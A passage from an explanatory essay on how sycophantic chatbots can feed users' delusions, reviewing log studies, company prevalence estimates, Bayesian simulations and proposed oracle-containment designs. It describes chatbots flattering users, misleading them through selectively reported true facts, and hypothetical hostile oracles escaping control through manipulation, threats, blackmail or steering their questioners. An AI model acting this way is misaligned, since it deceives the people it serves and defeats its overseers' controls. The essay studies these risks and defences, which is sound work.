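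If the flywheel is real, sycophancy is only part of the problem, because a chatbot also tends to stay consistent with its earlier statements. Users normally want this consistency, but it can preserve a mistake that the chatbot first made to please the user. Mehta and colleagues therefore recommend testing both whether a chatbot avoids endorsing a delusion and whether it can recover after endorsing one.

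Both self-influence pathways may look stronger than they are, because the statistical model allows for differences between people but not between one person's conversations. Someone might ask for a recipe in one conversation and discuss their cosmic mission in another. Delusional messages would then cluster in the second conversation because of its topic, even if no message influenced any other, and the clustering would look like lasting influence in the model. A baseline for each conversation would have helped to separate the effect of topic from self-influence.

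### Whether the chatbot changed the person

In these logs, what the chatbot had said helped to predict the user's next message, beyond what the user's own earlier messages could predict. Mehta and colleagues found this when they tested whether the chatbots merely echoed delusions that users had brought with them. They compared their original equations, which let users and chatbots influence each other, with a second version in which only users could influence chatbots. The original version fitted much better, with a test statistic of 2,988, when about 8 would have been enough for statistical significance.

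Economists call this *Granger causality*, a misleading name, because one thing can predict another without causing it. For example, a user might hint at a delusion so faintly that the labelling model misses it. If the chatbot picks up the hint and states the idea outright, and the user then does the same, the chatbot's statement predicts the user's even though the user already had the idea. The labels missed about one in five delusional user messages, so this could have happened often. The labelling model also saw the three messages before the one it was labelling, so an extravagant reply from the chatbot may have made it more likely to label the user's answer as delusional. The huge test statistic does not remove these problems, because with so many messages even a small bias can look highly significant.

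The study also had no comparison group. The researchers studied only people who had become delusional, most of whom felt that a chatbot had harmed them. Other heavy users might have heard the same grand claims from a chatbot and dismissed them. Including them would probably have made the chatbot's average influence look weaker. Comparing the logs with those of people whose delusions were unrelated to chatbots might show whether the pattern is specific to chatbots.

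A rival view is that technology shapes the content of delusions without causing them. Moore and colleagues mention a 1919 account of patients with schizophrenia who believed in an "influencing machine", with parts such as invisible wires connected to the bed. Radio and television later appeared in delusions too. On this view, a person who now believes a chatbot is sending them secret messages would once have believed the same about the radio, and would have become ill at about the same time without the chatbot. Supporters can add that encouraging a delusion isn't necessarily worse than contradicting it, because contradiction often fails to change people's minds.

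The comparison with radio is incomplete because a chatbot can reply. If a person believes that it has a message for them, it can confirm this within seconds and then help them work out what the message means, whereas a radio presenter never confirms a listener's belief. The rival view is also hard to reconcile with the fact that some of the Reddit users attached to spiral personas lost interest when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, although other causes may have contributed.

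Both sides could be partly right. Many healthy people hold strange beliefs, and a clinical delusion differs mainly in how much it preoccupies and distresses the person, and how firmly they hold it. Mehta and colleagues suggest that chatbots may turn a fairly harmless belief into a serious one by keeping the person occupied with it and confirming it. Chatbots would then often make delusions worse without being their original cause. This is the most plausible reading of the logs, in which users tended to set off sudden increases in delusional talk and chatbots tended to keep it going.

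Some of the harm outlasted the conversations. Moore and colleagues report damage to participants' relationships and careers, as well as one death. The statistical model cannot show how long anyone's beliefs lasted, because it records only what people typed. It also resets all influence to zero at the start of each new chat, even though people remember their earlier conversations.

Nothing suggests that these chatbots were trying to make anyone delusional. An AI that was trying to could introduce a false belief itself and learn from each of the user's answers which approach was working. It might also avoid cosmic language, since a sober and slightly misleading account of someone's colleagues would be harder for the person, or a labelling model, to recognise. The logs are therefore evidence that a loop can form without anyone intending it, but the fitted values are little help in estimating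 how fast a hostile AI could drive one. A mathematical model discussed in the next section suggests that careful reasoning may not be enough to escape such a loop.

### How common such conversations are

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published estimates based on far larger numbers of users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and about 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. The Decoder, a technology news site, calculated that with roughly 800 million weekly users, this is about 560,000 people a week. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026. If the rate had stayed the same, that would mean at least 630,000 people, but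 there is no particular reason to assume that it did.

These numbers do not measure how many people chatbots have harmed. People develop psychosis and mania without chatbots, and some of them will use ChatGPT, perhaps without any effect on their health. The signs are also so rare that a small error rate could distort the estimate. A detector that wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000 would produce a rate of 0.05% without finding anyone who was ill. OpenAI says that it has to accept some false positives to catch real cases, and that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

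OpenAI also estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut ChatGPT's undesirable replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65%. In a deliberately hard test, its automated graders approved 92% of the updated model's replies, compared with 27% for the previous version. These are the company's own measurements of the model's replies, and they don't show whether fewer users became delusional.

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic looked mainly at what the chatbot did. Their 1.5 million Claude conversations came from a single week in December 2025. A model rated each conversation's *potential* for harm, meaning whether it could distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, and checked separately for signs that it had. The potential for distorted beliefs was severe if Claude confirmed a user's delusion, such as that the government was plotting against them, or presented fabricated information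 as fact. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) received this rating. Severe ratings were rarer for distorted values, where users systematically left moral judgements to Claude, and for distorted actions, where they left many of their decisions to it.

People who talk to Claude about their lives face a higher risk than the average over all conversations suggests. About 40% of the conversations were about software development, and fewer than 1% of those had at least moderate potential for any of the three kinds of distortion, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. About one conversation in 300 contained severe signs that the user was vulnerable, for instance because of an acute crisis. More vulnerable users were also more likely to have conversations that could distort their beliefs, values or actions.

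In the rarer conversations where users had actually adopted a distorted belief, some ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or prepared public announcements. Most of these users still believed the distorted account when the conversation ended. Because the researchers examined each conversation separately, they could not follow anyone from one chat to the next. They might therefore have seen a spiral that developed over fifty short conversations as fifty mildly odd ones. Some of the people who donated their logs to Moore and colleagues had hundreds of conversations.

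The two companies' similar-looking rates measure different things. OpenAI counted people with possible symptoms, however well ChatGPT responded to them. Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which Claude behaved badly, whether or not the user was ill. Neither rate measures how many people lost touch with reality because of a chatbot.

The problem may have grown during 2025. Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 user-rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with at least moderate potential for harm rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June. People discussed risky topics more often, but that cannot fully explain the increase, because the rate also rose within those topics. New Claude models appeared at about the same time, but the increase was more gradual than one would expect if they were the only cause. Users may also have become more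 willing to confide in Claude, or different kinds of people may have started rating their conversations.

The ratings show how difficult it is to notice this kind of harm. Conversations in which users had acted against their own values received far fewer thumbs-up ratings than average, and many of those users expressed regret. Conversations in which users had adopted a false belief received more thumbs-up ratings than average. Someone who regrets sending a message that Claude wrote can mark the conversation down, but someone who now believes in a conspiracy thinks Claude helped them uncover it.

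Sharma and colleagues also checked whether the same bias appears in a preference model, which scores possible replies during training. They used 360 invented prompts designed to lead a chatbot to take over a user's judgement. Choosing the replies that the preference model scored highest did not make this behaviour much more or less common. Anthropic had trained the model to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may explain why its scores did not show the users' bias. However, using the model to choose replies did not reliably correct the behaviour either.

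## Why reasoning well and knowing the risk may not protect a user

Even a careful thinker may become delusional through talking with a chatbot, so the people this has happened to did not necessarily reason badly. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations of a user who never makes an error of logic. When the chatbot was sycophantic enough, many of the simulated users still became almost certain of something false.

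### How a perfect reasoner changes her mind

The simulated user follows *Bayes' rule*, which determines how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. Suppose she thinks vaccines are equally likely to be safe or dangerous. She then reads a report of a kind that would appear 60% of the time if they were dangerous and 40% of the time if they were safe. The report is 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous, so she multiplies her odds of danger by 1.5, from 1:1 to 1.5:1, which is a 60% chance.

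A second such report takes the odds to 2.25 to 1, or 69%. A report that points to safety cancels one that points to danger, so once she has read twelve more reports on one side than on the other, she is over 99% sure that side is right.

In the simulations, vaccines stand for any yes-or-no question, and the truth is that they are safe. The user starts at 50%, and each of the 100 rounds of conversation has four steps:

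1. The user states an opinion. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 60% chance that she says so.
2. The chatbot privately collects two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to safety and a 40% chance of pointing to danger.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial reply gives one of the two at random. A sycophantic reply makes whichever claim best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if the chatbot has to invent it.
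4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the reply was impartial.

The degree of sycophancy, written *π*, is the probability that any given reply is sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues define a delusional spiral as the user's growing confidence in the false belief. They call the spiral catastrophic if the user is ever at least 99% sure of the belief, even if she later recovers.

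### How often the simulated users spiralled

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each of eleven degrees of sycophancy. Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot. They were significantly more common when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, and at 100% they happened to half of the users. A completely sycophantic chatbot passes on no information about vaccines, so users tend to end up believing whichever opinion they happen to state early on.

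The table shows the chance, calculated from the model, that a user would ever reach 99% confidence in the false belief if the conversation had no time limit. It includes results for a chatbot that can choose which facts to report but cannot invent any. Fewer users reached 99% confidence in the simulations because those stopped at 100 rounds.

| Sycophantic replies | Chatbot can invent claims | Chatbot reports only true facts |
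|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 3% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 31% | 6% |
| 100% | 50% | 15% |

The researchers also simulated a chatbot that invented claims at random, regardless of what the user thought, to test whether false claims alone explained the problem. This chatbot caused fewer catastrophic spirals than the sycophantic one at every rate above zero. Random inventions partly cancel out, but sycophantic ones make the user more likely to repeat the opinion that prompted them.

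### Misleading someone with true statements

Developers might try to solve the problem by making chatbots cite real sources. The right-hand column of the table shows that this helps a lot but doesn't fully solve it, because a chatbot can still report facts selectively.

Suppose a chatbot has ten true reports about vaccines, six suggesting they are safe and four suggesting they are dangerous. A user who reads all ten ends up 69% sure that vaccines are safe. If the chatbot instead gives her only the four that suggest danger, and she assumes they are a random sample, she ends up 84% sure that vaccines are dangerous.

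In the simulations, an impartial chatbot reports a fact pointing to danger 40% of the time. A sycophantic one restricted to the truth reports such a fact only to users who say that vaccines are dangerous, but it can do so whenever at least one of its two facts points that way, which is 64% of the time. If every reply is sycophantic, a user's false belief tends to fade while she is less than about 71% sure of it and to grow once she is more sure.

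To keep the simulation simple, Chandra and colleagues gave the chatbot only two facts to choose from each round, which probably makes restricting it to true statements look more effective than it would be in practice. With ten facts to choose from, the chatbot would find one pointing to danger more than 99% of the time.

An experiment with 557 people suggests that selection has a similar effect on humans. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked participants to guess the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. The rule was only that all three numbers were even. A chatbot then showed participants two more sequences, and after each sequence they stated their guess and how sure they were of it. One version of the chatbot chose sequences that fit both the participant's guess and the real rule, such as 8-10-12 for someone who guessed that the numbers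 go up by two. Another version showed random even numbers.

Only 8.4% of people who saw the confirming sequences found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random ones. Confidence rose by 9.5 points out of 100 in the first group and fell by 56.8 in the second. Most of the second group still missed the rule, but they became much less sure of their wrong guesses. When GPT-5.1 had no instructions about which sequences to choose, its users did about as badly as those with the confirming chatbot. Only 5.9% found the rule, and confidence rose by 5.4 points. The task took about five minutes and nobody had any stake in the answer, so the results might differ for beliefs that matter to people.

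### Why a warning is not enough

Chandra and colleagues also simulated an informed user, who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but not how often. She estimates the rate from its replies while learning about vaccines.

Suppose she knows that exactly half of the replies are sycophantic. She says that vaccines are dangerous, and the chatbot supports her. It would support her 80% of the time if they were dangerous and 70% of the time if they were safe, so its support multiplies her odds by only 1.14 instead of 1.5. Her belief that they are dangerous rises from 50% to 53% instead of 60%. If she knew the exact rate, discounting the replies this way would be correct, and they would lead her towards the truth on average.

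In the simulation, the user has to guess how often the chatbot flatters her. Frequent agreement could mean that it is flattering her or that she is right. If it happens to look honest early on, she will give its later replies too much weight.

The warning still helped a great deal. PPC Land, a marketing news site, notes that the scale on the chart of informed users' results goes up to only 1.5%, compared with 60% for uninformed users. Informed users still had significantly more catastrophic spirals than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic. Spirals became rarer from 60% upwards because such constant agreement made the sycophancy easier to notice. Users who noticed it tended to stay near 50% confidence, so they avoided the delusion but did not learn the truth.

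Such low rates are to be expected, because a Bayesian whose assumptions are correct is rarely very sure of something false. If she starts at 50%, her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood is at most one in 99, averaged over the degrees of sycophancy she considered possible. The paper's title therefore makes the result for informed users sound worse than it is. The users who often spiralled were reasoning perfectly from a false assumption about the chatbot.

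Chandra and colleagues compare the risk that remains for an informed user to *Bayesian persuasion*, a result from economics in which a prosecutor wins extra convictions from a judge who knows what the prosecutor is doing. Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts anyone who is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. Without more evidence, she convicts nobody. The prosecutor then designs a test that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent ones. The judge knows that half of the flagged defendants are innocent, but her standard requires her to convict all 60.

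Warning users and also restricting the chatbot to true facts did not remove the risk. Informed users spiralled more often with a chatbot that selected true facts than with one that invented claims. The researchers suspect that selection is harder to detect, and the numbers above support this. A completely sycophantic chatbot that reports only true facts supports a mistaken user 64% of the time, and an impartial one supports a correct user 60% of the time, so the two conversations would look almost the same to the user.

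### Warnings given to real people

Real warnings seem to be less effective than the simulated one. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. Throughout the chat, some saw a banner with a warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Others saw the same warning with a statement that this had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

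Both sycophancy warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less and see it as less objective. Neither significantly changed how strongly people believed they were right or how willing they were to repair the relationship. A label that said only that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect on any measure. Similarly, disclosing an AI source did not reduce dishonesty in the dice games. However, the experiment does not rule out a small benefit from the sycophancy warnings. The results are compatible with the warnings reducing people's belief that they were right by up to 0.2 standard deviations, and the researchers had decided in advance that a reduction of 0.15 would be large enough to matter.

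Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may work by making people feel understood, a feeling the warnings did not change. The simulated user has no such feelings. She also checks every reply for signs of flattery, whereas people may notice a sign and explain it away. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues gave novices two chatbots for solving problems. One participant noticed that one chatbot warned about mistakes while the other just validated ideas, but thought their own phrasing of the questions might explain the difference.

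Two well-known cases also fit the model poorly. Eugene Torres, an accountant, came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks believed that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Chandra and colleagues note that both men kept spiralling even after they came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy. According to PPC Land, a former OpenAI safety researcher found that the chatbot had agreed with Brooks in 86% of exchanges. An ideal informed user should easily have recognised such frequent agreement as sycophancy. The simulation shows that some risk would remain even for perfect reasoners, but it can't explain most of what happened to Brooks.

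### Which assumptions matter

The results depend heavily on the 50% starting point, but few people think there is an even chance that they live in a false universe. Someone who gave the idea one chance in a thousand would need 29 more messages supporting it than opposing it to become 99% sure. At first they would mention it in only one round in a thousand, so the chatbot would nearly always be agreeing that the universe is real. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that a user who starts out more confident of the truth spirals less often. Their model therefore explains how a serious suspicion becomes a certainty better than it explains where an outlandish suspicion comes from.

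It is also unclear how often real chatbots pick the most flattering evidence available, which is what sycophancy means in the model. Chandra and colleagues cite an earlier study for a rough estimate of 50% to 70%. Batista and Griffiths report that the same study found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases, but that models switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7%. Neither figure measures how chatbots select evidence. The rate may also vary. *Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) describes an extension by Gallacher in which the chatbot adjusts its sycophancy to the user's satisfaction, which makes spirals develop faster.

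The simulated user also learns about vaccines only from the chatbot. Outside evidence would help, but she might need a lot of it. In the model, a random true fact favours the truth only 60% of the time, so on average, five facts move her as far towards the truth as one invented reply moves her away from it. Stronger evidence would help much more. A single fact that is 130 times as likely if vaccines are safe as if they are not would cancel twelve misleading messages, provided that she gave it its full weight.

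In an earlier paper, *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), Ghosh and colleagues examine what happens when outside evidence reaches the user through the chatbot. They measure the strength of a false belief by its log-odds, *H*, which is zero when the user is undecided. In the simplest version of their model, *H* changes at a rate of about (*a* − 2*r*)*H* while it is close to zero, where *r* is how strongly the user naturally drifts back towards doubt and *a* is the strength of the chatbot's echo multiplied by the user's fondness for flattery. A slight suspicion that the false belief is true therefore grows if *a* is above 2*r* and fades if it is below.

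Strong, authentic evidence lowers *H* and can reverse a spiral. But evidence that the chatbot has selected to suit the user's belief has the same effect as increasing *a*. If *r* is 0.5, for example, the threshold is 1, and a user with an *a* of 0.8 is safe until selected evidence adds more than 0.2. A chatbot's citations therefore can't replace evidence that the user finds independently.

*Teacher Knows It Best* simulates a network of users who talk to each other as well as to chatbots, and whose beliefs move towards those of their neighbours. Without intervention, the whole network stays deluded. A small number of well-connected "teachers", who steadily move towards the truth, can bring the others out of the delusion. This result depends on the assumption that teachers ignore everyone else's opinions and that nobody stops listening to them. The second part did not hold for Torres, who cut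 ties with his family on his chatbot's advice and so stopped listening to people who could have corrected him.

### If the AI chooses the belief

Chandra and colleagues' chatbot has no preference between the two beliefs, so even a completely sycophantic version deludes only half of its users. If it instead tried to convince everyone that vaccines are dangerous, and could invent claims, every uninformed user would be 99% sure after twelve replies. If it could only state true facts, it would still find a suitable one in 64% of rounds, whatever the user said. Users would then take about 43 rounds on average to become 99% sure, and nearly all would do so within the simulation's 100 rounds. The same restriction keeps a merely sycophantic chatbot from deluding more than 15% of users, but that is little evidence of how well the restriction would work against a hostile AI.

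The informed user would also be in more danger, because she has learned to look for flattery. Suppose she says that vaccines are safe and the chatbot, which can invent claims, contradicts her. A sycophantic reply would have supported her, so she concludes that this one must be impartial, gives it full weight and starts to trust the chatbot more. An AI trying to change her mind could therefore gain credibility by disagreeing with her. The one-in-99 limit no longer protects her, because it holds only if the chatbot behaves in one of the ways she has considered. She could consider deliberate persuasion as well, but the more strategies she allows for, the less she can learn from anything the chatbot tells her.

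## Designs that limit what the reader receives

A user who knows that an AI may flatter or deceive her still has to judge each reply. Some researchers have proposed designs that rely less on her judgement, either by limiting what the AI can send her or by removing its incentive to mislead her. Most of these designs predate today's chatbots and assume a far more capable AI that is trying to get something from the user. They address the risk from a hostile AI, which the evidence from flawed chatbots doesn't settle, but the work is almost entirely theoretical.

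### Precautions around an oracle

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined ways of controlling an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an AI that can act freely. It could still be dangerous, because its answers also affect the world. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) lists several ways an oracle could gain more control through its answers. It might manipulate the people who question it, pretend to be benevolent, offer bribes or make threats. It might also give useful answers whose side effects eventually lead to its release.

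People can make some of these methods harder to use. They can restart the oracle from the same saved state after every answer, so that it can't study one questioner over weeks. If they write all their questions in advance, no answer can influence what they ask next. Bribes and threats are less useful against a reader who has no authority to release the oracle or give it more computing power.

Each precaution has a drawback or a gap. A doctor with a fixed list of questions cannot ask what an unexpected answer means. Restarting the oracle erases what it has learned about her, but not what it learned about people in general from its training data. Her lack of authority makes little difference if she passes a harmful answer on to someone with authority.

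### Counting the bits

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume a worst case in which an oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and wants to escape, and at least one of its possible answers would eventually get it out. If the oracle can say anything, it will give that answer. One of their remedies is a *low-bandwidth oracle*, which has to choose from a list of answers that people already consider safe. In the most extreme version, the list contains only "yes" and "no".

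Two yes-or-no answers carry two bits and allow four sequences: yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no. Each further answer doubles the number. Twenty answers allow 1,048,576 (2²⁰) sequences, enough to pick out one chemical compound from a catalogue of a million.

Limiting each answer therefore doesn't limit the total. Plain text typically uses eight bits per character, so twenty one-bit answers are too few to spell a three-letter word. But someone who asks ten questions a day for 250 working days receives 2,500 bits, enough for about 310 characters. To limit the total, an organisation would have to set a single budget for all questions and count the answers given to all readers who might share them.

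Splitting a question between oracles is not always a safe way to get a longer answer. Suppose people trust any message of up to five bits, which allows 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and needs ten bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second. This is safe if they can check the first half, reward the first oracle and shut it down before they consult the other. If they can check only the complete answer, each oracle might supply half of a dangerous message. A single oracle that maximizes its total reward over several questions could also spread a dangerous message across its answers, so Armstrong and O'Rourke require it to maximize only the reward for its next answer.

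Nobody knows how long a message has to be to be dangerous. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited their AI to the message length and speed of a human, it still persuaded people about as well as coached debaters did. Replies would therefore have to be much shorter than a typical chat message to prevent persuasion altogether.

Low bandwidth protects a reader from long arguments and large numbers of doubtful claims, but not from a false answer. If a doctor asks whether a drug is safe and the oracle wrongly answers yes, that one-bit answer may lead the doctor to prescribe a drug that kills a patient.

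### Steering people with yes and no

Even a yes-or-no oracle might be able to steer people towards its own goal. One version of this argument supposes that the oracle answers truthfully until people trust it completely. It could then transmit a plan bit by bit, since any plan can be written as a string of ones and zeros. But somebody would have to ask questions such as "Is the first bit a one?", which nobody would do by accident. A malicious user might do so on purpose, to extract a complete program from an oracle that was supposed to be too restricted to provide one.

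An oracle can steer people without sending a hidden message, because people usually choose their next question based on the last answer. Suppose a research team asks whether a certain protein is worth studying. If the oracle says yes, they ask about compounds that act on it, and if it says no, they move on to another protein. After twenty such answers, the oracle has chosen which of 1,048,576 possible end points the team reaches. The team may feel it was in charge throughout because it wrote all the questions.

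The oracle can still steer the team only toward outcomes that the team's questions lead to, and the team can test the final compound before giving it to anyone. Writing the questions in advance would prevent this kind of steering, but the oracle could still give false answers.

Some questions give an oracle more influence than others. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider the worst to be those that let the oracle make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it. Suppose people ask which company's shares will do best next week, and give the oracle a reward of 1 if its choice comes first, 0 if it comes last, or something in between. Investors who hear the answer may buy the shares, and the oracle then earns a high reward for a rise it helped to cause. A better question has the same correct answer whether or not anyone hears the oracle's reply.

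They suggest a way to ask the oracle questions whose answers are hard to measure, such as which of several research projects to fund. People could fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The comparison may be entirely subjective, but then the oracle can get a higher reward by influencing the judges, much as the models in Williams and Carroll's experiments learned to manipulate the users whose approval they were trained on.

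### Short advice from a possible enemy

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to study how people should treat advice from an oracle that may be hostile. Before a chess game, a random draw gives the player an AI adviser that tries to help them win or one that tries to make them lose. Both advisers play far better than the player. The player knows the odds of getting each adviser but not which one they have, and a hostile adviser is likely enough that always following the advice would be worse than always ignoring it.

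Researchers could require the player to choose a move before hearing the advice, then let the player keep that move or switch to one the adviser suggested. This would show when the advice changed the player's move. They could also vary the length of the adviser's messages and whether the player can ask questions, to test directly how much limiting bandwidth protects a person.

A hostile chess adviser cannot recommend obvious blunders, because the player would stop listening. It needs moves that look good but turn out badly several moves later, so it has to understand both chess and how people think about it. A friendly adviser can also struggle to be believed, because the strongest move can look bizarre to a human and a hostile adviser can say anything a friendly one can. If players did best by following only advice they understood, that would suggest that readers gain more from explanations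 than they lose by letting the AI say more.

People who cannot judge advice may still be right to follow an adviser that is probably hostile. If a prize is behind one of ten doors, a random guess wins 10% of the time. Following an adviser that has a 20% chance of being friendly wins 20% of the time, because a friendly adviser always points to the right door. A patient who has run out of treatments is in a similar position, so a dangerous oracle might most easily influence people with little left to lose.

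Chess is much simpler than the questions people would want to ask a real oracle, and every game soon shows whether the advice was good. Miller and colleagues themselves consider oracles only moderately promising as a safety measure and expect them to work for a short time at best.

### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

A low-bandwidth oracle may still want to mislead its readers but have too little room to do it. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *counterfactual oracle*, is meant to remove the motive. The simplest way to do that would be to switch the oracle off before anyone reads its answer, so that it could never benefit from the reader's reaction. But then it would have no reason to give a good answer either. Their solution is to score a small, random share of the answers in secret:

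1. People ask about something measurable, such as the size of the next wheat harvest.
2. The oracle answers without knowing whether anyone will read what it says.
3. In most cases, the software shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then shows people the answer.
4. In the remaining cases, the software hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits for the harvest, compares it with the answer and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

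Let *p* be the probability that the software hides the answer, *F* the true size of the harvest, *o* the oracle's answer and *S* its score. Then

expected reward = *p* × (average *S*(*F*, *o*) when nobody reads *o*) + (1 − *p*) × 0

The score has to come from a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that the oracle gets its highest expected score by reporting its honest average estimate. A common choice is a fixed number minus the square of the error, where the fixed number doesn't affect which answer is best.

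Suppose *p* is 1% and the score is 100 minus the squared error. The oracle expects that if nobody reads its forecast, the harvest is equally likely to be 40 or 50 million tonnes. It considers three answers. The third would alarm governments so much that they would put the oracle in charge of the food supply.

| Forecast (million tonnes) | Average score if hidden | Reward if read | Expected reward |
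|---|---|---|---|
| 45, its honest estimate | 75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 50, an exaggeration | 50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 20, to cause a panic | −550 | 0 | −5.50 |

The forecast of 20 might give the oracle great power in the 99% of cases where people read it, but by then the software has already shut the oracle down with a reward of zero. In the other 1%, nobody reads the forecast, so nobody panics and the oracle gets a terrible score. Its best choice is therefore the honest estimate. Raising *p*, the chance that nobody reads the forecast, from 1% to 10% would multiply every expected reward by ten without changing which answer is best.

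Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. A public prediction influenced investors and customers, so the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60% of the predicted profit. For example, if a company would have earned 6 without a prediction and the network publicly predicted 6, the company earned 7.8. The network learned only from hidden predictions. Its error on those fell to zero, but its error on public predictions did not, because it was forecasting what each company would earn if the prediction stayed hidden.

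An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its public predictions would have learned to predict 10.5 for the same company, because announcing 10.5 makes the profit exactly 10.5. The announcement itself would have raised the profit by three quarters. The counterfactual oracle is less accurate about what happens when people read its answers, but it has no incentive to influence what happens.

### When an honest answer does harm

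A counterfactual oracle works only for questions that an automatic system can score. If people ask whether a medical treatment will work, somebody has to try the treatment even when the software hides the oracle's answer, because the answer is scored against the result. No automatic system can establish whether someone should leave their partner, or whether their theory of physics is profound, so a counterfactual oracle could not replace the conversations in which chatbot users have come to harm.

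Scoring so few answers also makes training slow. With a 1% chance of hiding each answer, the oracle would need about 50,000 questions to get 500 scores. When the software hides an answer, people have to manage without it. If they ask another oracle the same question, the first oracle's forecast might include the effects of people reading the second one's answer. That forecast would then no longer describe a world without any oracle's influence, which was the purpose of hiding the answer.

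Suppose the oracle accurately estimates that a bank would have a 5% chance of failing next year if nobody read the estimate. Depositors who read it might withdraw their money and cause the bank to fail, even though the oracle was not trying to harm it. People would have to consider the effects of even a true answer before publishing it, and the oracle is not rewarded for helping them do so.

Armstrong and O'Rourke treat the oracle as a system that maximises the reward they define, but training a system with rewards does not guarantee that it will pursue them. An oracle that instead pursued influence over people for its own sake would use the 99% of answers that people read to gain it. The design would then provide little protection unless people also limited how much information each answer could contain.

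### A sealed room with an operator inside

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, propose letting a person have a full conversation with the AI, and accept that it may influence them. The AI runs on a computer in a sealed room, where a human operator exchanges text with it and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. It is designed to maximize only the rewards in the current session. When the operator presses the button to leave, the session ends before the door opens, and the AI gets no reward for the remaining time. Persuading the operator to do something outside would therefore not increase the AI's reward, because the consequences would come after the session had ended.

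The room protects the outside world better than it protects the operator. The AI has an incentive to be convincing, but to be correct only as far as the operator can detect errors. Cohen and colleagues do not consider such deception dangerous, because people could discover a faulty solution and send in a team that understands the problem better. The team could also ask the AI for the best argument against its next proposal. Cohen and colleagues worry more about blackmail, in which the AI threatens to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it high rewards. They answer that the AI can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by leaving and doing nothing.

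This answer assumes that the operator leaves with their judgement intact. An AI that has earned high rewards by giving the operator a false belief has no reason to correct it before the door opens. The operator would then go home with that belief, even though the AI was not trying to corrupt them in order to influence the outside world.

Cohen and colleagues prove only that the AI will probably lose its incentive to influence the outside world eventually, as it learns how its rewards work. The proof assumes that an accurate model of the room takes less memory than a model in which outside events affect the rewards. Nobody could run the algorithm, also, because it would have to consider an enormous number of possible worlds.

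### Splitting the task so that nobody sees enough

In *Universality and security amplification*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagines many copies of himself working together. He defines an attack as a series of messages that makes a person stop behaving cooperatively. If a clever argument would make him sabotage the work, it would make ten copies of him do the same. He proposes dividing each question into pieces too small to contain an attack.

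Suppose a group wants to know whether some event helped to cause the Great Depression. One member might only have to say when the event happened. The same question could come up if the group were asking whether the Spanish flu caused the event, so that member learns little about the original question. Another member combines a few of the answers without seeing the rest.

Christiano measures the complexity of a question by how unlikely ordinary, harmless methods are to pick it. A question picked with probability *μ* has complexity −log *μ*, so a one-in-1,024 chance gives a complexity of 10 bits. Half the time, his method picks a larger question at random and then takes one of its pieces. A piece is therefore simpler than the question it came from if it could have come from many different questions. If every question has 16 pieces, a piece must leave out about five bits of information about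 the original question to be simpler.

Christiano hopes that people can keep dividing questions until every piece is simpler than the simplest attack on a person. The group would then be harder to attack than any of its members, and a group of such groups would be harder still. One could partly test this by showing people many random questions and checking whether any worked as an attack. He estimates that one person could generate about 200,000 questions in a year, so 100 million would take one person 500 years. He suspects that a deliberate search would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling, which would reduce the equivalent work to between six months and 50 years.

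He would feel fairly safe assuming that 100 million random questions include no attack on a careful overseer, and quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. Those numbers correspond to complexities of about 27 and 100 bits, and he does not know where between them the attacks would begin. These are one researcher's intuitions, and he is sure his definition of complexity is wrong. The dice games also give some reason for caution, because one short piece of advice made people lie more, although they had a financial motive to lie and nobody had trained them to resist.

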